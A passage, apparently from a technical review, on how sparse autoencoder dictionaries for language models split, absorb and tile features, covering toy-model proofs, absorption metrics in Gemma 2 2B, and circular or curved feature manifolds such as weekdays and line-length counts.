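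They then reproduced the effect in artificial data with no finer structure. The data formed two round clouds of points, each spread randomly around its centre. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one per cloud, but a suitably randomized autoencoder with enough latents reached a lower loss, whatever the strength of the L1 penalty and even with unlimited data. Shi and colleagues report that 1,000 latents did better than the best two.

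A small example shows why. Suppose that a cloud has its centre at $(3, 0)$ and, to keep the arithmetic simple, its random spread puts half of the points at $(3, 1)$ and half at $(3, -1)$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and shrinkage left aside, the possible dictionaries compare as follows:

| Dictionary | Latents | Squared error | L1 cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent pointing at the centre | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.60 |
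| The centre, plus one latent for each sideways direction | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| One latent pointing at each set of points | 2 | 0 | 3.16 | 0.63 |

Splitting the cloud gives the lowest loss, even though the sideways differences between its points are only noise. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the noise can point in many directions, so there can be many latents, each representing the points whose noise happens to point roughly in its direction.

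The loss would be exactly the same if the two sets of points were two kinds of base64, in which case splitting them would reveal a finer concept. The autoencoder is trained only on reconstruction and sparsity, and neither depends on whether later layers respond to the sideways difference. A lower loss in a wider dictionary is therefore no evidence that its pieces are concepts.

Makelov and colleagues suggest that over-splitting may seem wrong to a person, but that the two-valued property may not be part of the best sparse description of the model's internal states. One reason to doubt this is that they could edit the order of the names effectively using the supervised dictionary, which has one vector per value. The model's answer does not seem to depend on whatever else distinguishes the ten or more latents. However, the sentences all followed a few templates. An autoencoder trained on such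 uniform text has little else to describe, which may encourage it to divide the few properties that vary, so fragments may not be equally common in dictionaries trained on ordinary text.

### Telling the readings apart

Much of the evidence that researchers cite fits more than one reading. For example, the decoder directions for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain "blue", but the true-features conjecture also predicts similar directions, because the features have similar outputs. A readable label does not rule out a combination either, since "blue square" is readable.

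Geometry is more informative when it involves several latents at once. If the pieces are combinations, the difference between the latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" should equal the difference between those for "red square" and "red circle", because only the shape changes in each pair. If the pieces are finer concepts, there is no reason to expect the differences to match. Researchers could check whether the difference between the latents for "the" and "a" is the same across different branches of mathematics.

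Causal tests would be better. For the Einstein latent, one could subtract the part of its direction that the meta-latents explain, then remove only the remainder from the model's activations. If the latent is more than a combination of meta-latents, the model should get worse at facts specific to Einstein but still identify him as a famous German scientist. If removing the remainder has no effect, the latent is just a combination. The remainder will also contain the meta-SAE's errors, so the effect should be compared with that of removing a random vector of the same length.

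One can test suspected fragments by swapping them. In the name task, one could replace an active order latent with another that stands for the same order, and then with one that stands for the opposite order. If only the second swap changes how the model chooses between the names, the differences among latents for the same order don't matter for the task. Shi and colleagues found no study that had separated the causal roles of split latents in this way.

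Researchers can also vary the text used to train the dictionary while leaving the language model unchanged. Suppose they add many texts that pair two unrelated properties, such as recipes written in Welsh, and a "Welsh recipe" latent appears. If the model does not treat that pairing specially, this would suggest that the latent comes from the dictionary's training objective. The test is less decisive for pairings that the model does treat specially, because a rare concept may lack a latent until it becomes common enough in the dictionary's training data.

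Until someone runs such tests, any classification of the known cases is provisional. The base64 latent for encoded text is the best candidate for a finer concept, because it picks out a distinction nobody was looking for and no obvious pair of simpler features adds up to it. The mathematical "the" latents look more like combinations, and the name-order latents more like fragments. The strongest version of the true-features conjecture, that the finest pieces are always the real ones, already looks doubtful. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports that some broad features that disappear in medium-width dictionaries return in larger ones.

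## Why does a named feature stay silent where its name applies?

Sparsity favours a "blue square" latent that fires in place of "blue" and "square", and it has a similar effect whenever one property implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with a latent for "short" can activate one fewer latent by leaving its "starts with S" latent off. Someone relying on the label would expect the "starts with S" latent to fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues named this pattern *absorption*. On some inputs, a more specific latent supplies the general feature's direction, and the general latent fails to fire.

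### The missing "short"

They found it in Gemma 2 2B, on the first-letter task that they also used to count splits. Each prompt contains a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with a new word whose first letter the model has to give. They recorded the activations at the new word's token, then compared latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders, with a linear probe for each letter.

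In a dictionary for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". As a classifier for such words, it has an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt made of S words, it fires on every word except "short", although a probe correctly classifies "short" as starting with S and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires there instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, so it would not be labeled "starts with S".

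The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the words that activate it. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by this cosine, so the two differences roughly cancel. Latent 1085 therefore gives "short" about as much of the "starts with S" direction as other S words get, even though a search for S latents would probably miss it.

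Two ablations tested whether the model uses this contribution. Both measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Removing latent 1085 changed this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. The second ablation checked whether some other part of latent 1085's direction was responsible. It left the component along the probe direction in place and removed only the rest of the latent's decoder direction, and the effect disappeared. The model therefore relied on the small component along the probe direction to identify S as the first letter of "short". This is good causal evidence, but only for one word in one dictionary.

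### A toy model with a hierarchy

To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues built artificial data with four features, whose directions were perpendicular to one another in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. They trained an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly.

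They then changed one thing. Feature 1 still appeared on 5% of inputs, but only when feature 0 was also present, as "short" appears only when "starts with S" applies. Feature 0 is now the *parent* and feature 1 the *child*. The autoencoder learned this:

| Latent | Fires when | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | Feature 0 |
| 1 | Feature 1 is present | Feature 0 plus feature 1 |
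| 2 | Feature 3 is present | Feature 3 |
| 3 | Feature 2 is present | Feature 2 |

The decoder direction of latent 0 is exactly right, so comparing it with the true features would not reveal the fault, which is in the encoder. Latent 0 fires on 20% of inputs when it should fire on 25%, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8.

### Why the saving is free

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. Call the parent's direction $p$ and the child's $c$, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

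| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Child | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

With $\delta = 0$, each latent represents its own feature. With $\delta = 1$, the child has fully absorbed its parent. If only the parent is present, the parent latent has an activation of 1 and the child latent stays off, whatever $\delta$ is. If both are present, the parent latent's activation is $1-\delta$ and the child latent's is 1, so the reconstruction is

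$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, but the average L1 norm is

$$P(\text{both})\,(2-\delta) + P(\text{parent only}).$$

With the toy model's frequencies, this falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The proof allows the child latent's direction to be longer than one, which is not possible in most autoencoders. If the length is fixed at one, the activation must rise to $\sqrt{2}$, which makes the reduction smaller, but the total still falls to about 0.27.

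This suits the autoencoder better than the "blue square" latent does. Blue things and squares also occur separately, so a dictionary that adds a latent for the combination must keep the other two, which makes three. A child never occurs without its parent, so its latent never has to represent the child alone. Adding the parent's direction to that latent doesn't worsen the reconstruction of any input, and the dictionary still has two latents.

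If the child feature could appear without its parent, a fully absorbed latent would add the missing parent to the reconstruction, with a squared error of 1. When Chanin and colleagues let the child appear alone 5% of the time, the toy autoencoder learned a weaker form of absorption. Absorption doesn't depend on the L1 penalty either, since a BatchTopK autoencoder produced the same pattern in a larger toy model with 12 features.

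The proof compares only weights of this form, so it shows that absorption lowers the training loss but not that training must end in absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents a more general theorem that hierarchies among concepts naturally produce absorption patterns that are partial minima of the training loss. This would help explain why absorption persists even when researchers train carefully.

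### Measuring absorption

To count cases in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Use k-sparse probes to find the letter's main latents, including any harmless splits such as upper and lower case.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. On each of these words, estimate how much ablating each active latent would change the model's answer.
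4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they report that similar values give similar results.

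The rate is probably too low, because the procedure misses words where several latents share the absorbed direction and words where the main latent still fires weakly. The procedure also works only in the first 18 of the model's 26 layers. In later layers, attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model writes its answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

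*SAEBench* (2025) avoids this limit by replacing the ablation with a projection. A latent counts as absorbing if it supplies a large enough share of the activation's component along the probe direction:

$$\frac{z\,(w \cdot d)}{x \cdot d} \ge 0.4,$$

where $z$ is the latent's activation, $w$ its decoder direction, $d$ the probe direction and $x$ the model's activation vector. This version works at every layer and is much cheaper, but it no longer shows that the model uses what the latent supplies.

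### Width, sparsity and the comparison with probes

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. It showed no obvious pattern across layers and varied widely from letter to letter.

On average, the first-letter latents did not match the linear probe in any dictionary. Latents in very sparse dictionaries had high precision and low recall, and those in dictionaries with a high L0 had the reverse. The average F1 score peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. These ranges don't suit every letter, since a rare letter like Z did best at the lowest L0 available.

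The probe reads the letter's direction from the whole activation vector, so its output doesn't depend on whether the dictionary would represent that direction with latent 6510 or latent 1085. No choice of L0 can give a single latent this advantage.

Absorption interferes with control as well as detection. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named by switching off the latent for the true letter and setting another letter's latent to its usual activation. With the best dictionaries, the model often gave the new letter. But the effect varied between words much more than the averages showed, with the answer changing completely for some words and not at all for others.

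Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, repeated the measurement on 36 other dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, using the *SAEBench* criterion. In TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40, the average absorption rate was 22–32%. At an L0 of 160 or more, no TopK dictionary exceeded 2.4%. Three of the widest ones show what happens to a letter's main latent along the way:

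| L0 | Letter's tokens on which only a narrower latent fires | Chance that the main latent fires when a narrower one does | Precision of main latent | F1 of main latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 4% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 640, absorption disappears, but the main latent for a letter no longer picks out that letter and fires on at least half of the tokens of about nine different letters. A low absorption rate can also mean that there was never anything to absorb. In the sparsest ReLU dictionaries, the best latents for a letter covered as little as 9% of its tokens, and no other latent compensated for the tokens they missed. An absorption rate therefore means little without the precision and recall of the main latent.

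### What fires instead

In the proof, every token that has the child feature also has the parent feature. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that this almost never holds for real absorbing latents. Of the 7,067 absorbing latents they found, none fired mainly on tokens that also activated the letter's main latent. About half of the tokens that activated these absorbing latents did not start with the letter.

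In one dictionary with about 4,000 latents, the main latent for "s" misses 682 of the test tokens that start with that letter. Of these, 486 count as absorbed under the measure, 306 of them by a single latent. That latent fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with "s". Other absorbing latents stand for a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause", the last of which doesn't start with "h".

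In these cases, the saving has a drawback. If the "home" latent supplies some of the "starts with H" direction, it also does so on "zuhause", where another latent has to cancel it or the reconstruction gets worse. In practice, absorption evidently happens despite some error of this kind. The strict hierarchy in the proof explains "short" well, but most of the absorbing latents in these dictionaries only overlap with the general one.

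The names of the main latents were also slightly inaccurate. The best short description for most of them is "the letter near the start", and the latent for "b", for example, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". The researchers found a latent that fitted the letter closely in only 5% of the 936 combinations of dictionary and letter.

Absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that a letter's main latent missed across all 36 dictionaries, so silence has other causes too. For example, the latent for "b" misses many Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", but another latent had absorbed only one of the 84 such verbs that the probe still classified correctly. The model represents the first letter of these verbs only weakly, so the dictionary has little signal to capture.

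In TopK dictionaries with $k = 20$, the main latent's value before selection was positive on 85–96% of the tokens where only a narrower latent fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The encoder had detected the letter, but other latents outranked the main one. With $k$ at 80 or more, the main latent typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th, so raising $k$ a little would not have made it fire.

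Adding the absorbing latents to the detector is also not an easy way to repair it. In a TopK dictionary with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

### When can a dictionary keep two features apart?

A theory published in June 2026 by Dorrell explains absorption without reference to any particular encoder. It gives a condition that the latents of an optimal L1 dictionary must satisfy. For two latents $a$ and $b$, let $z_b$ be the activation of $b$ on an input and $m_b$ its average over all inputs. The quantity $z_b/m_b - 1$ equals −1 when $b$ is off and is positive when $b$ fires more strongly than its average. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder directions, then

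$$\min_{a\ \text{off}}\left(\frac{z_b}{m_b}-1\right) \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{a\ \text{off}}\left(\frac{z_b}{m_b}-1\right),$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which $a$ is off. The same must hold with $a$ and $b$ exchanged.

Suppose $a$ is "dog" and $b$ is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the minimum and the maximum are both −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate "dog" and "labrador" latents that fire wherever their names apply, whatever the angle between the two features in the model.

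The condition holds after absorption. In the toy model, the parent latent now fires on 20% of inputs and the child latent on 5%, and they never fire together. The child's quantity ranges from −1 to 19 when the parent latent is off, and the parent's ranges from −1 to 4 when the child latent is off. The decoder directions $p$ and $p + c$ have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, and its negative, −0.71, lies inside both ranges.

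Independent features satisfy the condition easily. So do correlated features, if each still covers its full range of activations while the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories satisfy it at any angle if each is absent at least half of the time. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of feature splitting. Splitting replaces a "dog" latent with a latent for each breed. Absorption also creates breed latents but keeps one for "any other dog". Judging by the texts that activate it, this remaining latent looks like a "dog" latent that fails to activate on some breeds.

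Dorrell tested the condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like that used in training. The same dictionary did show violations on code and on French and German Wikipedia, and these tended to be hierarchical. On French Wikipedia, for instance, a latent for French loan words fired every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" did. So two latents can satisfy the condition on one kind of text and form a parent and child on another.

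The condition is necessary for two latents to be free of absorption, but it is not sufficient, since the toy autoencoder still showed some absorption when the child appeared alone 5% of the time. The condition depends only on extremes, so a single input with a strongly active "labrador" and no "dog" would satisfy it for this pair. The theory also assumes an ideal encoder, which real autoencoders only approximate.

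### When the specific latents disappear instead

In a second analysis, *HiPACE* (September 2026), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues study when a family of related concepts collapses into one shared direction. They also call this absorption, but it is nearly the reverse of the "short" case, because the general latent survives and the specific ones are lost.

In their model, every child's direction is the parent direction $v$ plus a perpendicular part of its own, $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $\alpha$ sets how distinctive the children are. If $k$ children are present at once, say apple, banana and pear, the activation is

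$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_i r_i.$$

A dictionary can use one latent per child. The reconstruction is then perfect, and with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent the total cost is $\lambda k$. Or it can use the parent latent alone, at a cost of $\lambda$ plus the squared error $\alpha^2 k$ from ignoring what distinguishes the children. The parent alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

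With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and three children present, the threshold is 0.375. With only one child present, the parent latent is never the better choice, because it incurs the same penalty $\lambda$ as the child latent and also leaves an error. The formula therefore does not cover the word "short" on its own, and the paper's appendix states that the theorem does not predict the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured.

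On artificial data, directly comparing the two losses gave a changeover point within 15% of the formula's value in all 30 settings, though this mainly confirms the arithmetic. Trained TopK autoencoders were a harder test, and they matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

The evidence from a language model is more tentative. The researchers took families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word relations, and measured how much better a dictionary for Pythia-160M matched each family's shared direction than its members' directions. This difference should shrink as a family's predicted threshold rises. On families set aside for testing, the correlation was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and families with randomly swapped members did not reproduce it. But the researchers developed this measure after the one they had registered in advance gave a correlation of +0.41, when they had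 predicted −0.6 or below. They also had to use the size of a family instead of the number of its members present at once.

### Beyond spelling

First letters are a convenient test because the hierarchy is strict and the correct answers are known. Neither is true of most abstract concepts. An insult is usually hostile, but friends also insult each other in fun, so a latent for insults could not supply the whole "hostile" direction without making errors. Such loose implications should weaken absorption, but they also make it harder to detect, because people may disagree about whether the general latent should have fired.

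The mathematics isn't specific to letters, though, and there is some evidence of absorption in other domains. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained six kinds of autoencoder on representations of images, where a tennis racket implies tennis much as "short" implies S. They judged absorption to be a central obstacle to a usable hierarchy, including a graded form in which the general latent fires but too weakly. The pattern was similar across three different image encoders, so they attribute it to how autoencoders are trained. They could not fully measure how often a general latent fails to fire at all, because for most designs they matched general "parent" latents to specific "child" latents by how often the two fired together, so a parent that did not fire on most of its child's images would not have been counted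 as its parent.

The results for word meanings in Gemma 2 2B are mixed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared lists such as weekdays and months with broader groups such as time. For each list and group, they used the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. The list's latent did not lie inside the group's in 60% of the pairs, compared with 13% for random subsets of the group. The broad latents were not necessarily silent in these pairs. Across the kinds of nested concept they tested, most of them based on spelling, the broad concept's latent still covered the narrower one in 78–98% of cases.

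Absorption also seems too narrow to explain why features go silent in ordinary phrases. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares the latents active on a prompt before and after an adjective is added. The adjective should leave the original concept in place, but some of the original latents drop out. If absorption were the main reason, Matryoshka dictionaries, which aim to reduce it, should lose latents at a clearly different rate, but the trends were much the same as for other designs. Interference between overlapping directions also seemed too small to explain the losses. The latents that dropped out had slightly lower label scores than those that stayed active, so in some cases the name may never have fitted well.

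## What happens when a concept is a continuum?

A temperature, a year or a colour can take any of a range of values, unlike a yes-or-no property such as whether a word starts with S. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes how a model could represent such a concept. If the activation vector changes smoothly with the value, it traces a curve in activation space for a concept that varies along a line, such as time, a loop for one that runs in a circle, and a sheet for one with two independent values. These shapes are called *feature manifolds*. A manifold can take up more dimensions than the concept has. For example, a single angle fixes a position on a circle, but the circle takes up two dimensions.

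### Days of the week in a circle

The best-known example comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions in dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then looked at what each group reconstructed on its own. In both models, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order in one group's reconstructions, and the months did the same in another's. The circle's radius varied with how strongly the concept was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

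"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" counts a circle as one feature because no rotation of the axes splits it into simpler ones. Each coordinate of a point on the circle limits what the other can be. The latitude and longitude of a place, by contrast, might vary independently, in which case they are two features. Breeds of dog can also be separate features if each has its own direction and no two are active together.

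Mistral 7B uses its circle to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" It gets 31 of 49 right. When the researchers changed only the position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average, the answer shifted almost as much as when they replaced the whole activation, at least in early layers. GPT-2 also has a circle but gets only 8 of the 49 questions right, so finding such a shape doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. It is also unclear how common these shapes are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents and were surprised to find so few interpretable examples.

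### Covering a circle with arcs

A latent's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three latents to reconstruct a circle centred on zero. It can also use many more, each firing on a shorter arc. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions. Any point between two neighbouring directions is an exact sum of those two, and the average L1 cost is

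$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and an ideal encoder, and leaving shrinkage aside, the loss is:

| Latents | Arc on which each one fires | Average L1 cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240° | 1.65 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 | 0.255 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.05 | 0.211 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.01 | 0.201 |
| Unlimited | Approaches 0° | 1 | 0.200 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, and extra latents only reduce the penalty. The reductions get smaller but never reach zero, so splitting has no natural end. On a circle of hues, a "red" latent could split into "crimson" and "orange-red", and each of those could split again.

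Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle and observed this *tiling*. The loss kept falling slightly until the circle had taken up dozens of latents. They worried that a dictionary might use its latents to tile common manifolds rather than to represent rarer features.

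### A budget for latents

To work out how bad this could get, they treated training as a budget problem. Feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ of the dictionary's $N$ latents, which leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ whenever the feature occurs. The best dictionary minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

This assumes that every latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption, among other things, violates these assumptions.

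If every feature is either on or off, a second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss. The $N$ latents therefore go to the $N$ most common features, which agrees with the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found. Under the model's assumptions for manifolds, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, extra latents keep reducing the loss slightly even after a feature already has many.

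At the best allocation, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes. The value of another latent for feature $i$ is proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting this equal for all features gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, $\gamma$ is above 1 and the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets. The last feature to be discovered is roughly the one whose allocation has fallen to a single latent, so the number discovered is

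$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is $1.1/1.5 \approx 0.73$, so a dictionary 100 times as wide finds only about 29 times as many features. In a very large dictionary, the most common feature then takes up about 30% of all latents.

The formula gives every feature the same loss curve, which is unrealistic if most features are on/off. Michaud and colleagues therefore simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a simulated dictionary with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents went to the manifold. A rough calculation with $\beta = 0.1$ explains this split. Adding one more latent to the manifold lowers the loss by about $0.1 \times (9.7 \times 10^7)^{-1.1} \approx 1.6 \times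 10^{-10}$, in units of the most common feature's frequency. Using a latent for the three-millionth feature lowers it by $(3 \times 10^6)^{-1.5} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-10}$, which is about the same.

### Does this happen in practice?

Nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Michaud and colleagues looked at how often latents fire in Gemma Scope dictionaries and measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is $1+\alpha$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, and the harmful regime would not arise. Splitting and absorption also change how often latents fire, so this is weak evidence either way. To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from the surfaces of spheres. With six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling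 at 10,000 latents.

The best reason for optimism is that real features also vary in strength. When the researchers let the points lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2 units from the centre, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They don't explain why, but the thresholds are a likely cause. A latent that fires when its projection exceeds 0.92 covers an arc of about 45° on a circle of radius 1. On a circle of radius 2 it covers about 125°, and on one of radius 0.9 it never fires. A threshold that tiles the circle neatly at one strength therefore fails at others. The experiments covered ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, which both use thresholds. TopK autoencoders choose latents by rank, so this explanation may not apply to them.

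They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope directly. If thousands of latents tiled a low-dimensional manifold, many would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour, but few latents had a neighbour that close. In some dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined further, those neighbours were all dead. This is evidence against the extreme case in the simulation, but the test would miss moderate tiling. For example, $n$ latents evenly spaced on a circle have a similarity of $\cos(360°/n)$ with their neighbours, so it takes at least 26 latents to reach 0.97.

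### Nine manifolds in Llama

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues measured how dictionaries for a real model divide up manifolds. They wrote or collected texts that varied along nine concepts, including colour, temperature, age, weekdays and years, and recorded activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained five kinds of autoencoder (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) with 32,768 or 65,536 latents.

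They distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

| Pattern | Latents used in total | Which ones fire |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the manifold's dimensions | The same small group for every value |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few for each value, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many more | Several for each value, in overlapping groups |

To find out which pattern applied, Bhalla and colleagues picked latents one at a time, choosing those that explained most of a manifold, and measured how well the chosen latents reconstructed it. If the dictionary had captured the manifold, the score would have levelled off at about one latent per dimension. This standard is slightly strict, because a centred circle needs three latents for its two dimensions. But averaged over manifolds and autoencoders, the score levelled off well beyond this point. They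 conclude that the dictionaries are in the dilution regime, where they say the number of latents is often about ten times the number of dimensions, though they don't give a count for each manifold. That would be more latents than necessary, but far fewer than the millions in the simulation.

The tiles aren't always arcs, either. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some latents that fire on a particular final digit and others that carry information about the decade. Twenty latents, ten of each kind, could identify every year in a century, whereas one latent per year would take 100. For weekdays, TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, while L1 autoencoders divided it along straight lines. Individual latents matched poorly between designs, but the shapes they jointly reconstructed agreed well.

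The number of latents allowed to fire, $k$, also matters. In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, four of them present in each input, TopK dictionaries came closest to capturing the manifolds when $k$ was about 4. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when $k$ was smaller, and the dictionaries became diluted when it was larger.

If a concept is spread over a group of latents, someone has to find the group before naming it. Grouping latents by similar decoder directions worked for the weekday circle, but Bhalla and colleagues found this a poor way to identify the latents for colours, days or temperature. Grouping latents that tend to fire together or exclude each other worked better. They recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias this way without labels, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They still consider the method unreliable because many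 latents respond to several things.

### Counting characters with ten latents

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, suggests that tiling can stop even on a smooth curve. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to determine whether the next word will fit on the line. The study found that the model represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a curve that takes up about six dimensions. A straight line would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between counts to represent 150 different counts, and a curve avoids both problems.

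In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten were enough to cover the curve. Each fires over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. Usually two are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. When the researchers changed the count inside the six-dimensional subspace, they changed whether the model broke the line.

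Dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the endless tiling in the capacity model does not occur here, and suggest that the start of the line acts as a fixed point that anchors the tiles. They did see some splitting among latents with similar ranges. Three latents covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one was active on lines of any width, one mainly on wide lines, and one mainly near the end of the line.

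These latents were hard to name from examples. When the researchers browsed the texts that activated them, dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear only on artificial texts with known line widths and character counts. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports latents with similar hill-shaped responses in open models and finds that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

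### Continuous, or many similar features?

Good reconstruction can't show whether a concept is one continuous feature or many similar discrete features, because we can draw a smooth curve through any finite set of points and cut any curve into short pieces. Gurnee and colleagues treat these as two valid descriptions of the character count. They prefer the curve because it is simpler, and say that breaking it into latents incurs a "complexity tax".

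But the claims make different predictions about the points in between. If a feature is continuous, some inputs should produce intermediate activations, and the model should treat them as intermediate values. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on the weekday circle, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday, which is consistent with the circle representing continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift with clock times, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model also didn't seem to use the shift. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction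 outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts expressing uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between days either. The activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre. On ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the context moved all seven days together. Subtracting this shared movement left seven separate clusters.

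They also moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, the output changed more smoothly, probably because activations so close to the output translate more directly into scores for the next token. Smooth steering results, including those Bhalla and colleagues got by moving the activation between Wednesday and Thursday at layer 19, are therefore weaker evidence that the model has intermediate states, since the output can change smoothly without them.

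The results are good evidence that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. The steering result is the weakest evidence, because the model's scores for the weekday names account for some of the step pattern, and researchers don't fully understand why models are less sensitive in some regions than in others. Weekdays are also already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

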